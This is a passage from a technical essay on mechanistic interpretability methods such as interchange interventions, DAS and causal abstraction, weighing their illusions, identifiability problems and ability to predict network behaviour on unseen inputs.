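and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. Now take the base (0,1) and the source (1,1), and suppose h1 stands for the first input. Copying the first input should give "1 and 1", which is true. But the source's h1 is 0.60 and the base's h2 is 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network answers "false". The neurons are a rotated version of the inputs. Turning the hidden vector back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to x1 and x2, and copying the first of these produces the right answer.

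Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation automatically:

1. The researcher writes down the candidate algorithm and picks one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions k.
2. For a base and a source, the algorithm supplies the answer that the swap ought to produce.
3. The network runs on both inputs, which gives the states h_b and h_s at the chosen layer.
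4. A rotation matrix R turns both states. The first k coordinates of the source replace those of the base, and the inverse of R turns the result back.
5. The network finishes its run from the altered state. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the algorithm's answer more probable, and leaves the network's own parameters alone.
6. After many such pairs, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

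If the columns of a matrix P are the k directions that the search has found, step 4 amounts to

h_new = h_b + P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)

The researcher has to choose k, the number of dimensions to copy, in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes that choice with Boundless DAS, which learns a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that determines how many dimensions to copy. The paper applies this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of determining whether a price lies between two bounds. It reports good alignments between the model and algorithms that have two yes-or-no variables.

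Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. IIA was 100% for an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. They also got an IIA of 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. The candidate variable in that test was whether one of the differing words entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

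The two perfect scores meant different things. The researchers could split the language model's state into one part for each word, so the model had stored the two words but not yet the relation between them. They could not split the small network's comparisons this way.

The same confusion could arise with the flats, because a state that appears to hold "w1 is larger" might hold both weights. Take the base w = (3,2), d = (2,−1) and a source with w = (3,4). If the state holds only the comparison, swapping in the source's state makes the plain branching rule use d2 and give B. If the state holds both weights and the network multiplies them by d and adds the results, the total after the swap is 6 − 4 = 2 and the answer is still A.

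### Swaps in a network that generalises partly

Swaps can help resolve the ambiguity that wrong answers leave. For example, the weigher that reads a difference of −3 as −2 wrongly answers A for w = (5,2), d = (1,−3). A researcher who has already found the state that holds w2·d2 can take a familiar input with the correct product, such as w = (1,3), d = (1,−2), and copy its −6 into the failing run. The total becomes 5 − 6 = −1 and the network answers B. Everything after the product therefore works, and the fault lies in how the network reads the −3. A network that follows the patched branching rule has no such product to replace.

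An average IIA can hide a pattern like this. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes checking pairs of inputs individually. It calls two inputs interchange-consistent if swaps between them match the candidate's predictions for every variable, then looks for groups of inputs on which the candidate holds without exception. For the misreading weigher, every failure would involve an input with a difference of size 3. This result is far more useful than an overall score of, say, 93%, because it shows where the algorithm applies and what goes wrong elsewhere.

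### Pathways that normally do nothing

All of this assumes that the network uses the copied direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, shows how a swap can have exactly the predicted effect through a route that is otherwise inactive. In their example, a network has three hidden neurons, which hold x, 0 and x for an input x, and its output is 2·h2 + h3. The first neuron is not connected to the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

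Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying h3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Copying the direction halfway between h1 and h2 also changes the output to 5. The two runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, and the swap splits that difference equally, adding 2 to each neuron. h1, h2 and h3 become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. IIA would be perfect, although h2 never affects the answer in a normal run. No input produces the state (3, 2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines the general risk that swaps create states like this.

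Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. In this example, only h2 remains. It is zero in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing, which shows that the original effect was an illusion. If the effect had survived, it would have been evidence of a real pathway.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who work on DAS, disputed this criticism. They argued, among other things, that an explanation found by DAS still lets people predict and control the network, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). This is a fair defence if the goal is to steer a model, but it helps less if the goal is to learn which algorithm the model runs when nobody intervenes, because control through h2 gives no evidence about that.

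The training objective of DAS makes the problem more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, in published results, copying only a learned part of a state often shifts the output further than copying all of it. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score for DAS is two to three times the score for copying everything. They prove that, if one ignores curvature, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. In the three-neuron network, copying all of h1 and h2 has no effect because the misleading direction adds 4 to the output and the direction perpendicular to it subtracts 4.

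DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a direction's effect grows, even after the answer has changed. In a small Qwen model given film reviews, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training directions to match the effect of replacing the input, and most of the excess at the network's last internal state disappeared. Further inside the networks, directions trained with the usual objective also had effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

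Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend copying the whole state as a control. This suits the tasks they studied, in which the altered network should give the source's own answer, but it needs care when an algorithm has several variables. In the first swap for the flats, base and source both have a total of 1, so copying everything changes nothing. Copying the first product alone adds 2 to the total, and copying the second alone subtracts 2. Both effects are real, even though each is larger than the effect of copying the whole state. For a single product, a better control would be a set of pairs that differ only in that product.

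### Many explanations can pass

Even without illusions of this kind, more than one algorithm may pass the test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues test whether explanations of networks are identifiable in the same sense, using networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

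They first searched for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and then for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that passed every swap. This produced 159 perfect minimal mappings, and both algorithms had some. (A mapping is minimal here if no other perfect mapping assigns the same variables to wider ranges of activations.)

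One neuron can have several readings. Suppose a neuron outputs x + y, which is 0, 1 or 2. If 0 counts as "off" and 1 and 2 count as "on", the neuron computes "x or y". If only 2 counts as "on", it computes "x and y". Both readings describe the neuron accurately, and a network can use either gate to compute XOR.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. These counts are underestimates because the team tested only the sparser circuits.

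Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. A network trained on more tasks has fewer spare neurons, so there is less room for alternative mappings.

XOR is close to a worst case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. The two-flats task has 312 inputs, and a language model has vastly more. Size alone doesn't remove the problem, though. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, although that task, like XOR, has only two possible answers.

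The counts of rival explanations also include those that place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that matters less here than a disagreement about the algorithm. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many apparent rivals differ only in this way. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, using a task where the model continues a sequence of words by copying from an earlier occurrence. Some circuits came from prompts made of rare words and others from prompts made of common ones.

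The circuits for different groups of words had different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But connections found with one group also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states were also interchangeable between rare and common words.

These tests can detect a real difference between mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised pairing after another. In the six networks where direct ablations had already confirmed two separate mechanisms, the same methods found both. This is encouraging because a general rule and a memorised table are close to the alternatives being considered for the flats. For the Pythia models, the results show that rare and common words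 probably share a mechanism, but they don't show which algorithm it carries out.

A circuit's measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers test it. It can be up to 85 percentage points higher if they keep every outgoing connection of the parts they selected instead of only those in the circuit.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

A theorem in Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, goes much further than these counts. If alignment maps can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem covers interventions that copy states from other inputs, which are the ones researchers use in practice, and has five assumptions:

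- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different internal states.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If a state determines the whole input, a sufficiently flexible map can recover that input, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, carry out the swap and choose a state that leads to the required answer. The network then only has to convert that state into the answer.

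A network that multiplies and adds for the two flats gives the same answers as the patched branching rule on all 312 training inputs, so the theorem's last assumption holds for that rule. Some map therefore gives the patched rule an IIA of 100%, even though the network contains no exceptions and makes no comparisons. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain branching rule, but only because that rule gets 16 of the inputs wrong.

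Sutter and colleagues then tested how much of this happens in practice. They repeated the DAS experiment on matching pairs with a three-layer network, but replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. With rotations, IIA had dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons. With the more flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on untrained networks with random parameters, IIA exceeded 80% with the most complex map, where guessing would give about 50%.

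The same happened with language models. Pythia models were given a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and had to complete it with the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, yet the flexible maps reached nearly perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The theorem's last assumption is that the model can do the task, but these results show that this assumption matters less than one might hope.

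For an algorithm that first copies one of the objects and then computes the answer in one step, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, since the networks seemed to keep the necessary information. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

### An old argument about computation

Philosophers met this difficulty long before interpretability researchers did. An early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that changes in one match changes in the other. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that this theory makes computation trivial, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. If nothing restricts the mapping, one can label a rock's successive states as those of a program, and the rock then counts as running the program.

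In reply to Putnam's triviality argument, David Chalmers said that a system implements a computation only if it has separate parts that affect one another as the parts of the computation do, including in situations that never arise. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise. But in their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. The maps constructed in the theorem preserve causal and counterfactual relations, yet under them every suitable network still implements every suitable algorithm.

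They give an example of a map that works but seems wrong. Two circuits each decide whether two pairs of inputs both match or both differ. The first circuit compares the inputs within each pair, then compares the results. The second compares only the first pair, and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. One can still calculate the second pair's comparison from the two values this circuit computes, which gives a valid translation between the circuits. But "changing" that missing comparison involves rewiring the second circuit, not just setting one of its values.

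Geiger and colleagues accept that such a system implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map offers real control over it, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than explain a fixed list of answers. A contrived map is unlikely to help them make those predictions.

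### Ways to narrow the choice

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Their results give this some support. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, IIA with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while IIA with the most flexible map was almost perfect from the start of training.

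Allowing only linear maps has two weaknesses. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear map captures, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no pre-trained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps also leave many rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings even though they only copied whole neurons, which is stricter than allowing any rotation.

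Another option is to require that a map work on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, their flexible maps failed. Testing on new names can expose a map that carries out the algorithm itself by memorising the answers it needs. For the flats, one could fit the map on weights from 1 to 4 and test it on swaps that involve a 5. This restriction seems the most useful because it penalises memorising without assuming how the network encodes information. It isn't a complete safeguard, since the flexible maps did generalise to new inputs of the same kind.

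Untrained networks make a good control. If the same type of map, fitted to the same number of examples, scores 80% on a network with random parameters, then 85% on the trained network is weak evidence that training produced the algorithm. Researchers should report the difference between the two scores. Even a big difference doesn't identify the algorithm, because training makes useful information easier to extract, which could raise the scores of several candidate algorithms.

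Researchers can also accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same observations. Geiger and colleagues similarly judge an explanation by how well it predicts and generalises. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures match in the same way, and the proposed explanation is that the child first compares the pictures within each pair. This explanation predicts that the child should also be able to do the task with arrows, provided that they can tell up from down.

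Accepting rival explanations of the same network is reasonable if they make the same predictions. But the weighted sum and the patched branching rule disagree on some inputs with a difference of size 3, so anyone who accepts both still has to decide which to trust on those inputs.

### Saying what a swap assumes

Each of these restrictions is an assumption about the network, and researchers seldom state their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a good intervention score does not by itself justify the causal claim behind it. For instance, high IIA could come from a spurious alignment that the search learned. None of the ten well-known interpretability papers they examined had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, and eight relied at least partly on a score instead of stating those assumptions.

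Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers had such a section, but their coders read only titles and abstracts for that count, so they would have missed a section in the main text. The smaller audit is better evidence because it searched the main text, though the authors chose its ten papers deliberately and one person coded them.

They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. For the flats, one assumption would be that the direction copied for w2·d2 carries the product in ordinary runs. Researchers could test that directly by removing any part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeating the swap.

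### Better scores than IIA

IIA has a further weakness that more careful reporting won't fix. It checks only the final answer, and usually leaves alone the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't mention. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They assembled ten systems whose correct explanations were known, including a gas, a predator and its prey, a computer chip and a transformer compiled from a known program. They then created faulty explanations and tested whether more than thirty scores could detect them.

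Scores based on matching outputs did poorly, as one would expect. In six experiments designed to expose particular faults, IIA reliably detected only two. The team's own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It is the average mismatch between the algorithm and the network over randomly chosen interventions:

CAE = average of D(H after a change, τ(N after the matching change))

Here D measures how far apart two results are. An intervention may change several variables at once, and some interventions disturb parts of the network that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right. If disturbing those parts changes the results, the explanation is incomplete.

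That last step would help with the mixed network described earlier, in which a few neurons correct an attention head's answers on eight memorised cases. Under an explanation that mentioned only the head, those neurons would be irrelevant, but disturbing them would change the network's answers on the eight cases.

The number of interventions needed to expose a faulty explanation depends mainly on how rarely it fails. Méloux and colleagues found that if it fails on a share p of cases, the number grows in proportion to 1/p, whatever the size of the network, and that 30 were often enough. Only 5 of the 90 swaps of w2·d2 distinguish the two rules, so it would take 53 random swaps to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those five. A researcher who has written down both candidate rules can pick one of the five immediately.

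The causal abstraction error is calculated for a given alignment map and does not assess the map itself. It can rule out an explanation that ignores part of the network, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

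## Whether internal findings predict answers on unseen inputs

A contrived alignment map can give the wrong algorithm a perfect IIA, but it can't change the network's answers. New inputs are therefore the most demanding test of an explanation. Researchers usually develop an explanation by studying inputs on which the network succeeds. If the explanation is right, it should also imply what the network will do on untried inputs, including which ones it will get wrong.

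In the two-flats example, the misreading weigher and the patched branching rule fail on different sets of the 392 untied inputs with a difference of size 3. A researcher who has studied only familiar inputs can list the failures each explanation implies before running the network on any of the new ones.

The prediction has to be more accurate than simply assuming the network is always right. That assumption matches the patched rule on 90.8% of these inputs, so the inputs on which the explanations predict different answers should count most. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing explanations on controlled changes that leave the proposed mechanism intact and break the competing shortcuts. Such changes are hard to make because a difference of 3, which breaks the patched rule's shortcut, may also disrupt how a sound network encodes its input. A useful explanation therefore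 has to cover how the network encodes its inputs as well as what it does with them.

### 270 networks that could count or nest

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of prediction on 270 small transformers. They trained the networks to accept or reject sequences of up to 40 parentheses, using training data that fitted two rules equally well. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a sequence of length n.

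- The counting rule accepts the sequence if o(n) = c(n).
- The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that nothing closes before it has opened.

Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither. The team trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, the penalty on large parameters. They trained each of these 18 combinations 15 times, varying the random starting values and the order of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences that also satisfied both rules or neither.

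The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 sequences that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were incorrectly nested. A network should accept all of these if it only counts parentheses and reject them all if it checks nesting. Sixty-six networks accepted every sequence, and 61 of those had a single layer. Many deeper networks rejected most of the sequences. Eighteen one-layer networks accepted those that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest.

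| Sequence | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First symbol only | Equal counts and opens first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Familiar | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `((()` | Familiar | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| `())(` | New | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| `)()(` | New | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Li and colleagues take these groups as evidence that networks follow one rule or another, with no continuum in between, but their accuracy figures look less clear-cut. Of the 180 networks with two or three layers, only 28 rejected at least 90% of the badly nested sequences, and only three rejected them all. About 22 behaved mostly like counters. The other 130 or so generalised partly, and a score of 70% could come from a nesting rule with defects or from a collection of cues that usually gives the same answer.

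Changing only the random starting values, or only the order of the data, could move a network's score on the new sequences by more than 90 percentage points. Weight decay made behaviour more uniform, but it pushed one- and three-layer networks towards the counting rule and two-layer networks towards the nesting rule. Guessing the learned rule by asking which is simplest would therefore require knowing the architecture first.

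### Attention patterns that predicted the rule

The team next examined where each head attends from the marker at the end of the sequence, where the network gives its answer. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. A head counts as hierarchical if its attention separates violations from other positions, whether by favouring or avoiding them, on at least 80% of the sequences that contain both.

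Among the two- and three-layer networks that had a hierarchical head on familiar data, 96% rejected more than half of the badly nested sequences. The published figures imply that a little under half of the networks without such a head also did. Finding the head is therefore good evidence that a network has learned nesting, but its absence is only weak evidence that the network hasn't.

A fairer test is to apply the predictor to networks that were not used to set it up. Li and colleagues scored three predictors by how often each ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5.

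| Information used | Held-out networks chosen at random | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last column is more informative because, in a random split, the head rule gets part of its score from recognising depth, as one-layer networks never nest and never have hierarchical heads. The attention patterns still helped when the settings were new, although knowing the settings was almost useless.

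The general statistics, such as how far along the sequence the attention is centred, don't measure nesting, but they predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads. The activations clearly contain information about which rule a network will follow on new inputs. The researchers' interpretation of those activations has the advantage that people can understand it, but it did not make the prediction more accurate.

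A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the main one, so a network could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main one. These two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In 59 of the networks, Li and colleagues found an attention head that attends to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. About 76% of those 59 mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, compared with roughly two-thirds of all 79.

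That is a modest improvement. The name they gave these heads, "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", implies more than the evidence shows. In the familiar sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that finds the first auxiliary would attend to the same word. Attention on familiar data, like the model's answers, can therefore fit either rule.

### Removing the patterns

To test whether the parentheses networks depended on these patterns, Li and colleagues made every attention head attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar sequences fell by only 0.6% on average (0.5% in the first version of the paper). The effects on the badly nested sequences were large and correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effects on familiar data.

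Whether flattening attention made networks follow the nesting rule more or less depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend more to violations. Networks that had such heads on the new sequences followed the rule less after the heads' attention was flattened. Sign-matching heads attend more to violations only if the final position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend less to them. Networks with these heads followed the rule more after the ablation. So an attention pattern that predicted the nesting rule could come from heads that made the network follow it less. Removing one head at a time gave similar but weaker results.

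This result depends on how the heads are sorted. Li and colleagues sorted them here by their behaviour on the new sequences, while the prediction used their behaviour on familiar ones. When heads were sorted by their behaviour on familiar sequences, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting, so both types usually supported it. The two ways of sorting differ because some heads behave differently on the new sequences. Of the heads that tracked violations on familiar data, 23% no longer did so reliably on the new sequences, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations. In the question-forming networks, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

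It isn't mysterious that a pattern could predict a rule without carrying it out. A head in the first layer that attends equally to all earlier symbols can average +1 for each opening parenthesis and −1 for each closing one. At position j this gives

(o(j) − c(j)) / j

which is negative exactly when j is a violation. The first MLP can mark those positions, and a second layer can check whether any marks exist, again with equal attention. Wen and colleagues had already proved that equal attention is enough for a closely related task. But once the marks exist, later heads may attend to them for all sorts of reasons. A head that tracks violations therefore shows that an earlier layer has computed them, whatever the head itself does with them. This would also explain why no first-layer head in any of the networks was hierarchical.

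The same could happen with the two flats. If a head's attention rose and fell with w1·d1 + w2·d2, that would be evidence that the network had computed the total, but removing the head might still leave every answer unchanged.

### Vestigial and backup circuits

The 18 first-symbol networks are puzzling because they were almost perfect on familiar data, where their rule would score only about 75%. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks contain a vestigial circuit that helped early in training, and that the networks later learned to suppress it on familiar inputs but not on new ones. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, a technique that tends to remove parts a network no longer needs. Other one-layer networks also seemed to pass through a first-symbol stage on their way to counting.

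More simply, a network could accept a sequence only if the counts are equal *and* it begins with an opening parenthesis, as shown in the last column of the first table. That single rule is correct on every familiar sequence. On the new ones, where the counts are always equal, it gives the same answers as checking the first symbol alone, without the network having to suppress anything. But weight decay would plausibly remove the extra condition too, since equal counts are enough on the training data.

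An interchange intervention could distinguish the two accounts. A researcher could run the network on `(())` and replace its record of the first symbol with the one from a sequence that begins with a closing parenthesis, leaving the count unchanged. The network should still accept if it suppresses the first-symbol circuit on familiar inputs, but reject if it needs both conditions.

Li and colleagues also propose that flattening the attention did so little harm on familiar data because of backup circuits, which would take over when a researcher disables the main mechanism but become unreliable on new inputs. Here too, a simpler explanation fits the data. Familiar sequences can be classified by counting alone, and equal attention is well suited to counting. A network that had learned to track nesting could therefore lose that ability without making any more mistakes on those sequences.

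Both explanations support Li and colleagues' practical conclusion that a failed ablation on familiar data is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. The component may matter only on inputs the researcher has not yet used.

### Whether prediction is enough

Li and colleagues defend an instrumentalist view of their results. Instrumentalists hold that a scientific theory needs to predict observations, but its concepts don't have to correspond to real things. On this view, it doesn't matter whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, as long as researchers can use them to predict which networks will follow it. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without knowing the mechanism.

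A realist can reply that a correlation is only known to hold in the population where it was measured, and that telling when it will stop holding requires knowing its cause. The training settings, for example, were the best predictor until the researchers tried new settings, when they became nearly useless. The attention patterns also lost accuracy, but less. Measuring such a correlation also requires many networks whose answers on the new inputs are already known, so someone with one large language model and no comparable population can't do it.

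The realist has the better case on the question of which algorithm a network has learned. In this study, "nesting" describes a network's answers, which several procedures could produce, so correctly predicting that a network will reject `())(` does not establish how it does so. But instrumentalists are right that the prediction is valuable in itself, and a correct description of a mechanism would be of limited use if it predicted nothing new.

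Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the realist side in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model, would answer correctly after a change to its prompts. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lies between two bounds, and one change was to replace the dollar sign with a lira sign.

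Their most successful method uses a mechanism that researchers have already located by swapping internal states. It takes the state for a variable, such as whether the price is above the lower bound, from the run on the new prompt and copies it into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the resulting answers match what the algorithm predicts, the model probably computed the variable correctly on the new prompt, so its answer there is probably right.

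A classifier trained on the model's last internal state ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 95.5% of the time on the original prompts, which used dollar signs. When lira signs replaced the dollar signs, this fell to 63%, no better than using the model's own confidence. The method based on the mechanism fell from 91% to 86%. The mechanism-based method was the best predictor in eight cases across five tasks and ten kinds of change.

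These results are compatible with the findings on parentheses, because Li and colleagues predicted which of many networks would follow a rule, while Huang and colleagues predicted which answers of one network would be right. The second approach works best when researchers know the mechanism well. Its advantage over the model's confidence was smaller on a broad multiple-choice exam, where the mechanism was less well understood. Some early-layer states had a high IIA, and so strong causal effects, but predicted correctness poorly. This is probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

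### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Causal explanations also depend on simplification. Researchers often reduce activations to a few directions or sort them into clusters, then interpret the result. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) warned in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that this can discard what matters for generalisation.

Two-layer transformers were trained to predict the closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. This requires finding the most recent bracket still open. The networks were perfect on new sequences with familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

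The team then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways and ran each simplified network alongside the original:

- They projected the queries and keys onto their few strongest directions.
- They replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

The network simplified to four directions made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but it did much worse on new ones, which the original still answered almost perfectly. Simplifying by clustering caused the same kind of gap. Anyone who judged the original by either simplified version would have underestimated how well it generalised. By contrast, the version that gave all its attention to one position matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

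Part of the reason seems to be that the strongest directions carry coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. This is usually enough to find the right bracket in familiar sequences. Finer differences in depth account for little of the variation between activations, so the simplification discards them, even though the network needs them on harder inputs.

Clustering is especially relevant here because it turns a graded quantity into a list of cases. Suppose a network for the two flats weighs perfectly, even when a difference is 3. A researcher studies its differences on the training inputs, finds four clusters at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and replaces every difference with the nearest one. The simplified network matches the original on all 312 training inputs. On the new inputs, it treats 3 as 2 and makes the same mistakes as the misreading weigher, while the original network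 gets every input right. The researcher would have good evidence that the original network uses a list of cases, but that conclusion would be wrong.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on four-layer transformers trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java code did not reduce the match. The head that mattered most apparently copies names from earlier in the code. When the network had to repeat a name, simplifying that head left 75% of its predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in the other languages.

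The networks were small, and fitting the simplifications to more varied data might have narrowed some of these gaps. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for interpretability, and attempts to rewrite transformers as readable programs have tended to fail on networks that do not generalise. A simplified model should therefore have to reproduce the original's outputs on new inputs, including its errors, before anyone treats it as the original's algorithm.

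### Looking for what several networks share

Another way to separate an algorithm from the accidents of one training run is to compare networks. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for small subspaces of activations that a task depends on and that recur in independently trained transformers. The method stacks the activations for many inputs in a matrix H, and the sensitivity of the outputs to each activation in a matrix J. It then factorises their product:

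H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

The leading columns of U, mapped back through Hᵀ, give the directions that both vary across inputs and affect the output. Schiffman calls their span an algorithmic core if keeping only those directions preserves performance and removing them reduces performance to about chance.

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers on the same four-state Markov chain. Their parameters had almost nothing in common, but each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. The cores were nearly perpendicular to one another, yet a linear change of coordinates made their contents almost identical. Schiffman also fitted a matrix to each core's step-to-step changes. The matrix's eigenvalues, which determine how quickly the chain settles and whether it oscillates, closely matched the chain's. This is strong evidence that the networks had learned the chain's dynamics, and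 Schiffman found it without first guessing the form of the answer.

Results on networks that add modulo 53 are relevant to the idea of backup circuits. As training continued with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed the same, but the number one had to remove to destroy performance rose sharply. The networks were spreading the same computation over more and more frequencies. Deleting any one part of such a network could have little effect even though every part contributes to the computation.

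Cores also exist in large language models. In six models from four families, a single direction controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. In one example, reversing the activation along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. This establishes that the models use a variable for grammatical number, but not how they compute it. One model could find the subject by a general analysis of the sentence and another by matching a list of common patterns, and both could store the result along one direction.

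For the same reason, the size of a core would not distinguish a weighted sum from branches. A network that chooses between flats A and B may end with a one-dimensional core under either rule. The values along that dimension would be more useful. With w = (4,1), the weighted sum is 2 for d = (1,−2) and 6 for d = (1,2), so the value in a weighing network's core should change. In a network that follows either branching rule and passes on only the difference it uses, the value should stay the same, because that difference is 1 in both cases.

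The Clock and Pizza algorithms both represent totals as positions on circles, so the rotations that Schiffman found in the addition networks probably can't tell them apart. Focusing on what networks share is also risky when generalisation is partial. Parentheses networks that differed only in their random starting values could differ by 90 percentage points on new inputs. A core common to all of them might contain only the count they need for familiar sequences and leave out the part that determines how each one generalises.

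### Testing whether two networks work the same way

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an algorithm without requiring anyone to say what the algorithm is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible network, so they work with samples:

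1. For each of the two networks, they make a variant by altering components that play no part in the behaviour. The variant should still use the same algorithm.
2. They measure how well a linear map can translate one network's activations into another's.
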